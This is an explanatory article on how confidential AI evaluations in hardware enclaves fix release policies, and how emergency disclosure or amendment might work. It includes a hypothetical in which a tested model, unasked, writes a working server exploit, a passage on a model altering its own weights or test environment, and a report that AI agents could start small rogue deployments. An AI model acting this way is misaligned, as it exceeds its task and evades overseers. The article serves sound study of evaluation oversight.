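# Emergency disclosure and amendment of pre-agreed release policies in confidential AI evaluations

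## How a release policy governs a confidential evaluation

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it gives useful help to someone building a weapon. In a confidential evaluation, the company or state that owns the model (the model owner) and the outside body that tests it (the evaluator) hide their materials from each other. Before the test, they agree on a release policy, the rules on which results may leave the evaluation, in what form and to whom. Pilot projects in 2024 and 2026 put part of such a policy into code and ran it on hardware designed so that neither side could look inside.

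The parties write a release policy for the results they expect, but a test can turn up something alarming that the agreed outputs do not cover. Emergency disclosure means releasing more than the routine outputs because a finding suggests serious and urgent danger. Amendment means replacing the policy with a new version under an agreed procedure, for example to cover such findings in future. Few people have written about either in AI evaluations, so most tested practice comes from medicine, computer security, auditing and treaties, and applies only by analogy.

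### Why each side has secrets

The evaluator keeps the test secret because a model owner that has seen the questions can train on them, on purpose or by accident, and a good score then means little. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, Google DeepMind, 2026) compares this to a student glimpsing the exam paper. Accidental training on test questions seems to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the joint technical report on the 2026 pilot, cites *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang, Fan and Liu, 2024) as strong evidence of leakage in roughly half of the 31 models analysed. That fraction may be Trask and colleagues' own reading, since MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the abstract of the 2024 paper doesn't give one.

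An evaluator who tests a model through its owner's API, the interface customers use to send prompts, sends the owner every question in plain text. The owner can promise not to log the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that promise. Some test material is also dangerous itself. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, give the example of secret information about bioweapons, which a government evaluator could hardly send to a company's servers.

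The owner's secret is the model, above all its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with a copy can run. The weights require a very large investment and may be dangerous in the wrong hands. The inference code that runs the model also contains trade secrets. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has received a leading company's weights unencrypted just so that it could protect its test. So until recently one side always had to take the risk, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the nonprofit that built the software for both pilots.

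### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave is a hardware-isolated computing environment that should keep its contents from both parties and from whoever operates the machine. As Trask and colleagues describe it, the chip manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys that key when the enclave stops. A cloud provider that physically inspected the memory would find only encrypted data.

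Attestation is a signed report from the hardware stating which code the enclave is running. As each layer of software loads, the previous layer computes the new layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip signs the collected hashes with its key. Before sending any data, each party checks the signature, confirms that the report is fresh by looking for a random number the party has just supplied, and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. The expected hashes come from rebuilding the software from public source code. If the rebuild does not produce an identical file, the hash shows only that some fixed program is running, and outsiders cannot tell which one.

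All this assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. The more important gap here is that an enclave runs whatever program it holds, and attestation would succeed even for a program that copied the weights to a public website. The owner and evaluator therefore rely on the program they agree on to protect them from each other.

### The policy and its output schema

In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which a language model acts as the trusted intermediary. The millionaires agree on the model, the prompt, the inputs (two 32-bit integers) and the outputs, which may only be the word "first" or "second". The agreement on outputs is a small output schema, the part of a release policy that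 lists the permitted output fields and the values each may take. A field with two permitted values can carry at most one bit per run, whatever the code or the model does internally. The rest of the release policy specifies who receives the output and what they may do with it.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 pilot, in which the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic tested this process with nothing confidential at stake. They ran GPT-2, a small public model, against five rows of a public biology dataset. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock data and submitted it with explicit policies on inputs, outputs and running conditions. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The enclave then ran it, delivered the result to that researcher alone, wiped what was left and shut down. The whole process took 28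 minutes and 3 seconds, of which computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time reaching agreement, even though they were all on one call and working with a toy example.

Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the dataset. Beers and Toner point out that in OpenMined's deployments up to then, the model owner had the right to approve or refuse every question. An output schema agreed this way contains what both sides were willing to release, and a model owner has little reason to propose a field for bad news.

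An open-source prototype, auditor-in-a-box, goes further and puts the whole agreement into one document, the plan. The plan sets out the inputs, every step of the computation (program code word for word, or a prompt to a named open language model) and the outputs. Both parties sign it, and the enclave runs what they signed. A final step of ordinary code can reduce the release to a single yes or no. A party that the language model wrongly flags can appeal inside the enclave with further evidence. For questions that nobody thought to ask, the design relies on a human auditor who returns periodically to write new plans, so an unforeseen danger is not addressed until the next visit. The prototype runs example plans from start to finish but is not ready for ordinary use.

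### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a commercial model with real secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest of its family. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it in separate runs. AVERI's prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. They came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the consortium MLCommons runs, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's institute used its own prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context.

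Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model owner gathers its weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code, and the two confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it. Hosting brings a single privilege, the power to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its attestation.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties can exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
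5. Each party uploads its code and private assets, and may hide passages of code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it. For the hidden passages, a tool called syft-restrict certifies that they call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to the recipients that the parties chose when they submitted the code, either one of them or both.

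In the sixth step, each side needs to know that the other's code cannot leak anything, though neither will show all its code. Trask and colleagues address this by noting that even secret code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that are not themselves secret. If every operation in a hidden passage is on a list of harmless operations, the passage cannot leak anything.

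This did not fully work in the pilot. Rewriting Gemini's inference code to use only open-source operations was too large an engineering job, so some proprietary functions stayed in, and AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the list. Google told AVERI, which accepted the setup. The attestation also had weaknesses. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders cannot rebuild it to an identical file because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI had to rely on Google when checking Google's machine. A year earlier, Shumailov and colleagues, most of them also at Google, had written that graphics chips like the H100 used in the pilot lacked the in-memory confidentiality that enclaves on ordinary processors provide.

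These were probably reasonable things for a research institute testing a small model to accept, but a rival company or a foreign government would find them much harder to accept. Other setups need not include Google in the verification path. The 2024 pilot ran on Microsoft's cloud and used attestation services from Microsoft and NVIDIA, and anyone both sides trust could run such a service.

### A running example

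Both pilots were cooperative, and nobody has reported an emergency in either. In a hypothetical case that shows the difficulty, Developer A and Developer B are rivals. Each wants assurance that the other's next model will not help anyone make a biological weapon, so they have hired an evaluator to test both models, starting with A's. Under the release policy, A, B and the evaluator each receive the same three fields, and the enclave then wipes itself.

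| Field | Permitted values |
| --- | --- |
| Biology result | pass or fail |
| Score band | 1, 2, 3 or 4 (4 is the most capable) |
| Run hash | a 256-bit fingerprint of the full record of the run |

The biology result and the score band allow 2 × 4 = 8 combinations, so together they carry at most 3 bits. The hash reveals nothing readable, but anyone who later obtains the record can hash it and confirm it is genuine. The hash is also the only field with room for a hidden message, so both developers have reason to study the code that computes it.

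During the test, A's model works through its biology tasks on a simulated laboratory computer. It does poorly on them, but without being asked, it finds a serious, previously unknown flaw in common server software and writes a working attack on it. The schema has no field for this, so the enclave releases only "pass", band 1 and a hash. All three are accurate, and B concludes from them that A's model is fairly harmless.

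### Who can know of the finding

Under the policy as written, nobody has seen the attack, so nobody can raise the alarm. The evaluator holds the same three fields as the developers and cannot disclose what the enclave never released, however conscientious its staff are and whatever its contract permits. Once the enclave has wiped itself, the evidence is gone too, and the hash corresponds to a record that no longer exists.

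An evaluator who reads the transcripts, the full text of what the model produced, is in a very different position from one who receives only aggregate metrics. AVERI read the transcripts in the Gemini pilot. Trask and colleagues' diagram of the general framework shows the enclave sending "aggregate metrics" to the evaluator, but in their account of the experiment, AVERI decrypts the outputs and its staff judge them. MINT Research, drawing on AVERI's own report of the pilot, confirms that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the run. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, mostly qualitative with some small-scale figures, and no score was made public. According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

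If Gemini had produced something alarming in answer to one of the cyberattack prompts, a person at AVERI could have read it, and Google would have depended on AVERI to tell it about the output. The enclave controlled where the outputs went first, but not what AVERI did with them after decryption. From that point, the release policy relied on the organisations keeping their promises to each other.

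Rivals have a reason to avoid this arrangement, since transcripts reveal a lot about a model and the evaluator may be one of the rivals. If B tested A's model, A would insist on releasing only the three fields. Parties that trust each other less are therefore more likely to choose a policy under which nobody can learn of a danger that the schema doesn't cover.

Code inside the enclave can detect things that no person sees. The parties could include a program that reads every transcript and looks for signs of hacking. But someone would have to think of this beforehand, even though the test is meant to be about biology, and the program can report only through a field that the policy provides. Without such a field, the detection is erased with the rest of the memory. Shumailov and colleagues suggest in a footnote that parties might give a trusted model limited authority over which queries to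 run, balanced against their need for control, but they do not extend this to deciding what to release.

A halted run is a signal that needs no field. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a highly capable model tried to alter its own weights or its test environment, the enclave's hash would stop matching the attestation and the run would halt immediately. It is hard to see how this would work for changes made during the run, since they describe the hashing as happening when the software loads. Even if it did, A and B would learn only that the run had stopped, and they couldn't distinguish this from a crash.

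## Why rules are fixed before results are known, and whether they should bind absolutely

Developers A and B could have let the evaluator read everything the test produced and then decide what to release. That would have revealed the server attack. There are still three reasons to fix the rules first. An owner won't hand over its model without knowing what may be released. Whoever chooses after seeing the results can release only the ones that suit them. And someone who has just seen something frightening may judge badly.

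All three support writing a rule early, but they differ in how strongly they support a rule without exceptions. The theory comes mostly from economics and the data from medicine and psychology, so almost all of it applies to AI evaluations only by analogy.

### Assurance for the owner

Suppose developer A has submitted its model without any release policy and the evaluator is reading the transcripts. A can no longer withdraw the model. An evaluator that cares about public safety will release anything that makes the public even slightly safer, since it no longer gains anything by withholding information. The next developer sees what happened to A's model and does not submit its own.

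Economists call this problem time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody use it without protecting the inventor. But if a government did this every time, there would soon be few new inventions.

In their general two-period argument, people make decisions x1 and x2, a policymaker chooses policies π1 and π2, and S measures how well society does overall. The first decision, x1, depends on what people expect π2 to be. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose π2 treats x1 as settled, and so ignores the effect of π2 on x1. Waiting gives the best result only if π2 has no effect on x1, or if changes in x1 make no difference to S. Neither condition is likely to hold in an evaluation, where x1 is A's decision to submit its model and π2 is the evaluator's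 decision about what to release.

The argument for fixing rules in advance applies even when the evaluator is careful and unbiased. In Kydland and Prescott's model, a policymaker who shares society's aims and knows what its actions will do still gets a worse result by choosing the best action each time than by following a rule. The parties can still change the rule later if both consent, because then the owner isn't exposed to someone else's decision.

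There seem to be no data on how release terms affect AI companies' willingness to take part. In the Gemini pilot, Google relied on AVERI's promises, which suggests that some owners need less assurance than the theory implies. However, the model was small and AVERI was not a competitor.

### Choosing what to reveal after seeing it

A well-known argument in economics implies that selective disclosure should often fail. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that could hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller foresees this, so he states the true number.

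The same reasoning works with score bands. Suppose A can decide after the test whether to publish its band, and wants B to think its model is weak. B considers the four bands equally likely. If B responded to silence by assuming the average, 2.5, A would gain by publishing a 1 or a 2. Silence would then mean a 3 or a 4, which average 3.5, so A would publish a 3 as well. A would then stay silent only with a 4, and B could infer the band from the silence. Economists call this unravelling.

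If unravelling always worked, there would be less need to fix the rule beforehand. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, shows that it works when communication costs nothing and the person deciding can detect any withholding. Neither condition holds in confidential evaluations. Publishing a transcript can expose trade secrets, so an owner has innocent reasons to keep quiet, and B may not know whether there is anything to withhold.

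An invented example shows why the second failure matters a lot. Suppose half of all runs crash without producing a band, and B can't tell a crash from a refusal to publish. If A hides only 3s and 4s, two thirds of the runs with no published band are crashes, and B's best guess for a model without a published band is about 2.8. A is then better off hiding a 3 than publishing it, and much better off hiding a 4, but it still publishes a 1 or a 2. The unravelling therefore stops halfway, and the more capable half of the models stay hidden.

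People also seem to be less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) report a simple laboratory game in which senders could disclose or withhold what they knew. Senders disclosed favourable and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Frontier developers are presumably more suspicious of their rivals than the participants were of each other, but they get little feedback, since a hidden danger may never be discovered.

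A fixed output schema avoids the problem for the fields it contains. The enclave releases the biology result whether it is "pass" or "fail", and A has no say in it after the run. A can still be selective earlier, when the parties negotiate which fields to include. If A refuses a field for cyberattacks, B can reasonably treat the refusal as evidence about the result, but only if B thinks A already knows the result from private testing.

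The evaluator can be selective too. If B tested A's model and could decide afterwards what counted as an emergency, it could publicise A's worst outputs and withhold the reassuring ones. It could also declare an emergency to obtain transcripts it wanted for other reasons. A badly designed emergency exception therefore brings back the selective disclosure that the fixed rule was meant to prevent.

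### Judgement under alarm

Alarm plausibly distorts judgement, but this is the least documented of the three reasons, at least for evaluators. Someone who has just read a working attack can easily picture the damage. The harms from disclosing it, such as the owner losing secrets or future owners avoiding evaluation, are spread out and come later. Evaluators may also have only hours to decide.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a similar problem in saving for retirement. A person wants to restrict their future choices because they expect to be tempted to spend, but they also want to keep some freedom because they may learn something that makes spending sensible. In the model, θ is how much they need the money now and W is the value of what they save. When the moment comes, they multiply W by β, which is at most 1. With β = 0.5, they act as though θ were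 twice as large as it is. An alarmed evaluator with the same bias would treat a moderately urgent finding as a very urgent one.

Amador and colleagues note that if an outsider could verify θ, a contract could state what to do for each value, and commitment would not conflict with freedom. The conflict arises because only the person deciding knows θ. Under certain conditions on how needs vary, the best rule is to set a minimum level of savings and allow free choice above it. Everyone whose need exceeds some threshold saves that minimum, however large they claim the need is. For evaluations, this suggests letting the evaluator choose how much to release up to a cap, and not raising the cap for evaluators who express more alarm.

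I would be wrong to carry the cap over too literally, so two limits matter.

Amador and colleagues assume that needs have a known maximum, whereas nobody knows the worst thing an AI model might produce. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the paper's results and showed that the best rule can deliberately require people to waste resources, even those with the greatest need. For evaluations, this leaves room for an exception that the evaluator may use only if it accepts some loss.

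### Absolute rules, built-in exceptions and open breaches

Under an absolute rule, the enclave releases A's three fields and nothing else, whatever the test finds. A can check the whole promise by reading a short piece of code, nobody has to interpret a word like "serious", and B can't invent an emergency to get at A's secrets. But the server attack stays hidden. The people whose servers are at risk never agreed to the rule, and it is hard to see why a contract between A, B and the evaluator should settle what happens to them.

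An absolute rule may also be less believable than it seems. Kydland and Prescott's other example is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never build flood defences there, but once houses exist, defending them is worth the money, and people who foresee this build anyway. An evaluator whose staff read transcripts is in a similar position. It can promise silence about any finding, but an owner may doubt that its staff would keep quiet about a working weapon. The absolute rule is most believable when the evaluation runs in an enclave that wipes itself, because nobody can learn of the danger and so nobody can disclose it.

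A rule can instead contain its exceptions from the start. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a rule that prescribes the same action in all circumstances, such as never giving flood relief, from one that varies the action with the circumstances. Both constrain the policymaker in advance. A and B could add a fourth field, "working attack found", with the values yes and no. The enclave would run any attack code against a clean copy of the server software and report whether it gained control. The schema would then carry at most 4 bits instead of 3, and the evaluator would have no more discretion than before. An exception checked this way is the verifiable case in Amador and colleagues' model, where commitment and flexibility don't conflict.

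This only works if somebody thinks of the field beforehand. Halac and Yared make the same point about fiscal constitutions, the rules that limit government spending. They argue that such rules can't prescribe a policy for every possible shock, so some discretion may be optimal. The parties could add a general clause covering "any other serious danger", but somebody would then have to decide what that means after seeing the result, which brings back the worries about selective disclosure and alarm. A general clause is probably still worth having if someone other than A or B applies it and it releases very little.

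The remaining position, which resembles civil disobedience, keeps the rule strict on paper but accepts that a person may break it in an extreme case if they do so openly and take the consequences. The prospect of punishment discourages people from acting on weak evidence, and a rival has no clause to exploit. But punishing the evaluator doesn't give A its secrets back. The approach also depends on one person's courage, so two equally good evaluators could behave differently. If everyone expects such breaches and forgives them, owners will treat them as an unwritten exception, with vaguer limits than a written one. The approach also wouldn't help in the running example, where nobody could break the rule because nobody saw the attack.

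### How much participation an exception can cost

The main argument against exceptions is that they scare owners away. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how many owners would have to leave before an exception did more harm than good.

Suppose that under a strict rule 80% of owners take part and 40% of the dangers found lead to action. If the test finds every danger in the models tested, then 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of all dangers lead to action. Suppose also that allowing an exception raises the share of found dangers that lead to action from 40% to 90%. The exception then does better as long as participation stays above 0.32 / 0.9, or about 36%, so more than half of the participating owners could leave before the strict rule did better.

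This case for exceptions looks strong largely because of the 40% figure. If owners usually learn of dangers in their own models and fix them, a strict rule might lead to action 80% of the time. The threshold then rises to 0.64 / 0.9, or about 71%, and losing a few cautious owners could cancel the benefit.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms. The table below includes them for 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous. It assumes the exception cuts participation to 60% and wrongly triggers on 2% of the safe models tested.

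| | Strict rule | Rule with an exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models tested | 800 | 600 |
| Dangerous models tested | 8 | 6 |
| Dangers that lead to action | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| False alarms | 0 | about 12 |

The exception leads to action on 2.2 more dangers and causes about 12 false alarms, or between five and six for each extra danger. A false alarm does little harm if it means one confidential phone call to the owner, but it does great harm if it means sending A's transcripts to B, and owners who hear about that will leave.

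Another omission is that owners of dangerous models have the most reason to stay away, which could reverse the result. The 36% threshold applies to participation among these owners. If 60% of all owners took part but only 30% of those with dangerous models did, the exception would lead to action on 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of dangers, which is worse than the strict rule. The calculation also treats all dangers as equally bad and leaves out the value of routine results lost when an owner stays away.

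### What happens to fixed rules in medicine and psychology

Researchers who run clinical trials have to state beforehand which outcomes they will measure, for much the same reason that A and B fix their schema. Otherwise they could measure many things and report the ones that came out well. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether researchers keep to the outcomes they stated. The team compared the reports of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 with the plan registered before each trial started.

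In 58 of the 67 trials (87%), researchers departed from their plan without disclosing it in the report. They correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes they had promised and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. All five journals had publicly endorsed the reporting standard that these reports broke.

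An enclave would prevent this kind of switching in its own output. When people write the report, as AVERI did for Google, the evidence from medicine is more relevant. It suggests that a written rule has little effect when the body responsible for enforcing it doesn't much care.

COMPare also gives evidence on whether people break rules openly. Because there are often good reasons to change an outcome, Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers declared the change. Doing so would have taken one sentence, yet researchers declared only 13.7% of their new outcomes as new.

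Psychologists have a similar practice, preregistration, in which they post a time-stamped plan before they see their data. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the articles that carried a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* from February 2015 to November 2017. They found 38 plans and set aside 11 that were too vague or too hard to identify. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plan fully and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 (89%) left at least one departure undisclosed, and nine of those disclosed none.

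Some departures that Claesen and colleagues counted were trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81, and disclosed the change. The sample was also small and came from the early days of preregistration at one journal. Later work reached similar conclusions, though. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of its sample kept to the plan or disclosed every departure. *Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting such departures, describes perfect adherence as the exception.

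Fear may partly explain why researchers don't disclose departures from their plans. In the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of researchers who had never preregistered a study worried that departing from a plan would damage their credibility. Among those who had preregistered one, 17% said they had run into this problem. People will tend to keep quiet if they are penalized for disclosure but usually not for silence. An evaluator that might lose contracts for openly breaching a release policy faces a similar choice, and could say nothing or tip someone off privately.

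A written plan still helps when people break it, because others can see that they did. *It's Ariely time* (2024) discusses a psychology paper on pledges whose abstract called the study preregistered, although the analysis didn't match the plan. Readers could see the mismatch because the plan was public. Release policies are often confidential, but A and B each hold a signed copy and could compare it with what was done.

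### When a departure is justified

Psychologists generally don't treat a preregistered plan as absolutely binding. The Center for Open Science's *Preregistration* says the main goal is to help readers distinguish what researchers set out to test from what they discovered along the way. A plan is therefore still useful if researchers depart from it, as long as readers know they did. Rubin (2025) objects that this distinction has no agreed formal definition.

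The psychologist Daniel Lakens proposes a stricter standard in *When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024). The reasons he gives for departing from a plan include gaps in the plan and assumptions that prove false. He asks researchers to judge each departure by how it affects the validity of the conclusion and the severity of the test, which is roughly how likely the test was to expose a false claim. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) supports Lakens and his colleagues on the value of preregistration.

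If the evaluator's biology test has a broken answer key, repairing it departs from the plan but improves the test, and the evaluator could justify the repair without knowing A's score. Emergency disclosure is different because the result is the reason for departing from the rule. In psychology, that is the most suspicious kind of departure. Lakens's test therefore doesn't directly justify emergency disclosure, but it suggests asking how often any exception would be triggered if there were no danger. The parties can only answer that if they write down the condition before testing begins.

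Clinical trials have a practice closer to the emergency case. In many large trials, a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians reviews the results while the trial is running, and the doctors treating the patients don't see them. The trial's plan sets stopping boundaries, numerical thresholds for ending the trial early. These have to be strict because each review is another chance to mistake random variation for a real effect. Checking a useless drug five times at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 14% chance that at least one check wrongly shows an effect.

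Committees generally treat these boundaries as guides to judgement, so crossing one doesn't automatically end the trial. Members also consider side effects, the quality of the data and results from other studies. They can recommend stopping for a harm that no boundary covers, which is the situation A's server attack creates.

The committee's independence suits AI evaluations well, and so does its limited power, since it usually makes recommendations to the trial's sponsor rather than publishing the data itself. Its statistical methods are less suitable, because a committee compares two groups of patients over months or years, while an evaluator may have one transcript and a few hours. The committee also has to see the data, so for A and B to copy the arrangement, A would have to let an independent person read its model's transcripts, at least when a program inside the enclave flags one.

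## What current AI evaluation agreements let evaluators disclose

Most evaluations of leading AI models don't use an enclave. The model owner lets the evaluator's staff test its models and read internal documents, and a contract limits what they may publish. These evaluators could well notice a server attack like the one in the running example, because they can often read what the model wrote. The contract determines whether they could tell anyone.

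In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced agreements with embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for weeks or months. The published accounts cover reports and redactions in some detail but mention no clause for urgent danger. The contracts aren't public and could contain one. Below, "not found in the public terms" means only that the published accounts discussed here don't mention a term.

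### Prior approval and the silent exit

In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI said that evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran on a model after its release. Results from testing before release fell under a nondisclosure agreement or needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI had the final say on which of those results went into the system card, the document it publishes alongside a model. Evaluators therefore had the least freedom to publish before release, when a warning could still have stopped a dangerous model from reaching the public.

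METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, saw more when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. For a review in October 2025, METR read an unredacted internal critique by an Anthropic team and asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist of assumptions that the assessment depended on. METR could not publish the answers. In March 2026 it reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) promised to publish an updated review if Anthropic's changes to the public version materially affected METR's opinions.

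METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, had looser terms. It assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

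METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve the final text. METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date to notify them, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information they supplied. METR describes this as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

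However, each company could leave without a public announcement any time before it approved non-public information for the report. METR calls this the option to "exit silently".

Developers that leave an assessment silently can hide alarming findings. Suppose an industry has 20 developers and 8 of them join an assessment. The evaluator finds something alarming at 2 of the 8, and both leave silently. Readers then see six developers with nothing alarming and 14 that are absent from the report, although the real rate among those tested was 2 in 8. Even a reader who knew that two developers had left would put the chance that any particular absent developer was one of them at only 2 in 14, or about 14%. The 12 that never joined make the two that left harder to identify, much as crashed runs made it harder to detect that developer A had hidden a high score band.

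If the evaluator announced departures, both companies would look suspicious, and they might prefer to stay and let the finding appear.

In the pilot, all four named companies stayed to the end, and METR's conclusions were not especially flattering. The report leaves open whether any other company joined and left. The option to leave could also have influenced the report even if no company used it, because each company could threaten to leave while METR was deciding what to ask for. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships shaped the exit option and some smaller decisions, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

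If METR found an urgent danger, the company would learn of it from METR's private report and could use its exit right before approving the release of any non-public evidence. METR's staff would then know about the danger but have no approval to disclose that evidence.

### The negotiations over editorial control

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But in an October article carried by The Indian Express, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over publication. Its two anonymous sources, who were familiar with the talks, said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators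 seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to the company while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

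These replies leave room for companies to control much of what evaluators publish. Reuters also saw a type of contract that AI companies already use with some evaluators, which can bar the evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covers most of what an evaluator sees on site, the clause gives the company something close to a veto over publication.

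Reuters reported that the companies worried most about embedded staff carrying trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry has some basis. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

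AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026) asks companies to choose evaluators that they don't own or govern and that keep full editorial control. It says that payment must not depend on the findings, and that companies should embed several organisations and let them say publicly where their conclusions differ. It also asks evaluators to be open about their methods, their access and the terms of the work. Reuters reports that the letter calls for protection from retaliation, and that more than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October, including neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

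METR published proposed standards on 14 October. According to Reuters, they would have developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication of assessments, and be transparent about redactions and limits on access. That transparency would let readers consider what a report's writers were able to see when judging it. Private interviews would help evaluators learn of dangers, since an employee may be reluctant to mention a problem in front of a manager.

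No law or agreed standard settled what evaluators may disclose. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in late September, listed independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures but did not specify how it should work. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without standards the companies could use their control over access to influence what evaluators report.

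### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with "employee-like access". A Reuters report carried by CNA describes three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
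| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. The two sides fixed these categories beforehand, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR said its report will describe the limits of its work.

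It isn't clear what the narrow categories are. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, a shorter version of the Reuters story, lists customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture as material Anthropic may redact. The longer version and Clubic describe the same material as off limits to METR from the start. This matters because METR can object to the redaction of a passage it has read, but it may not know what was in a file it never opened.

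A separate Anthropic project gives some idea of how such categories can look in a contract. Anthropic let METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford analyse about 250,000 conversations with Claude, and limited its review rights to user privacy, its own confidential information, research accuracy, and information that could help people break its usage policies. The last category would cover the text of a working cyberattack, which is reasonable. "Confidential information" could cover much more, depending on how it is defined.

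SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. So the evaluator has the weakest right to disclose findings in one of the areas where they could be most dangerous. The right to approve the whole text gives Anthropic more power than it would need to remove dangerous details, though some caution is sensible because a careless report on biological weapons could help somebody build one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

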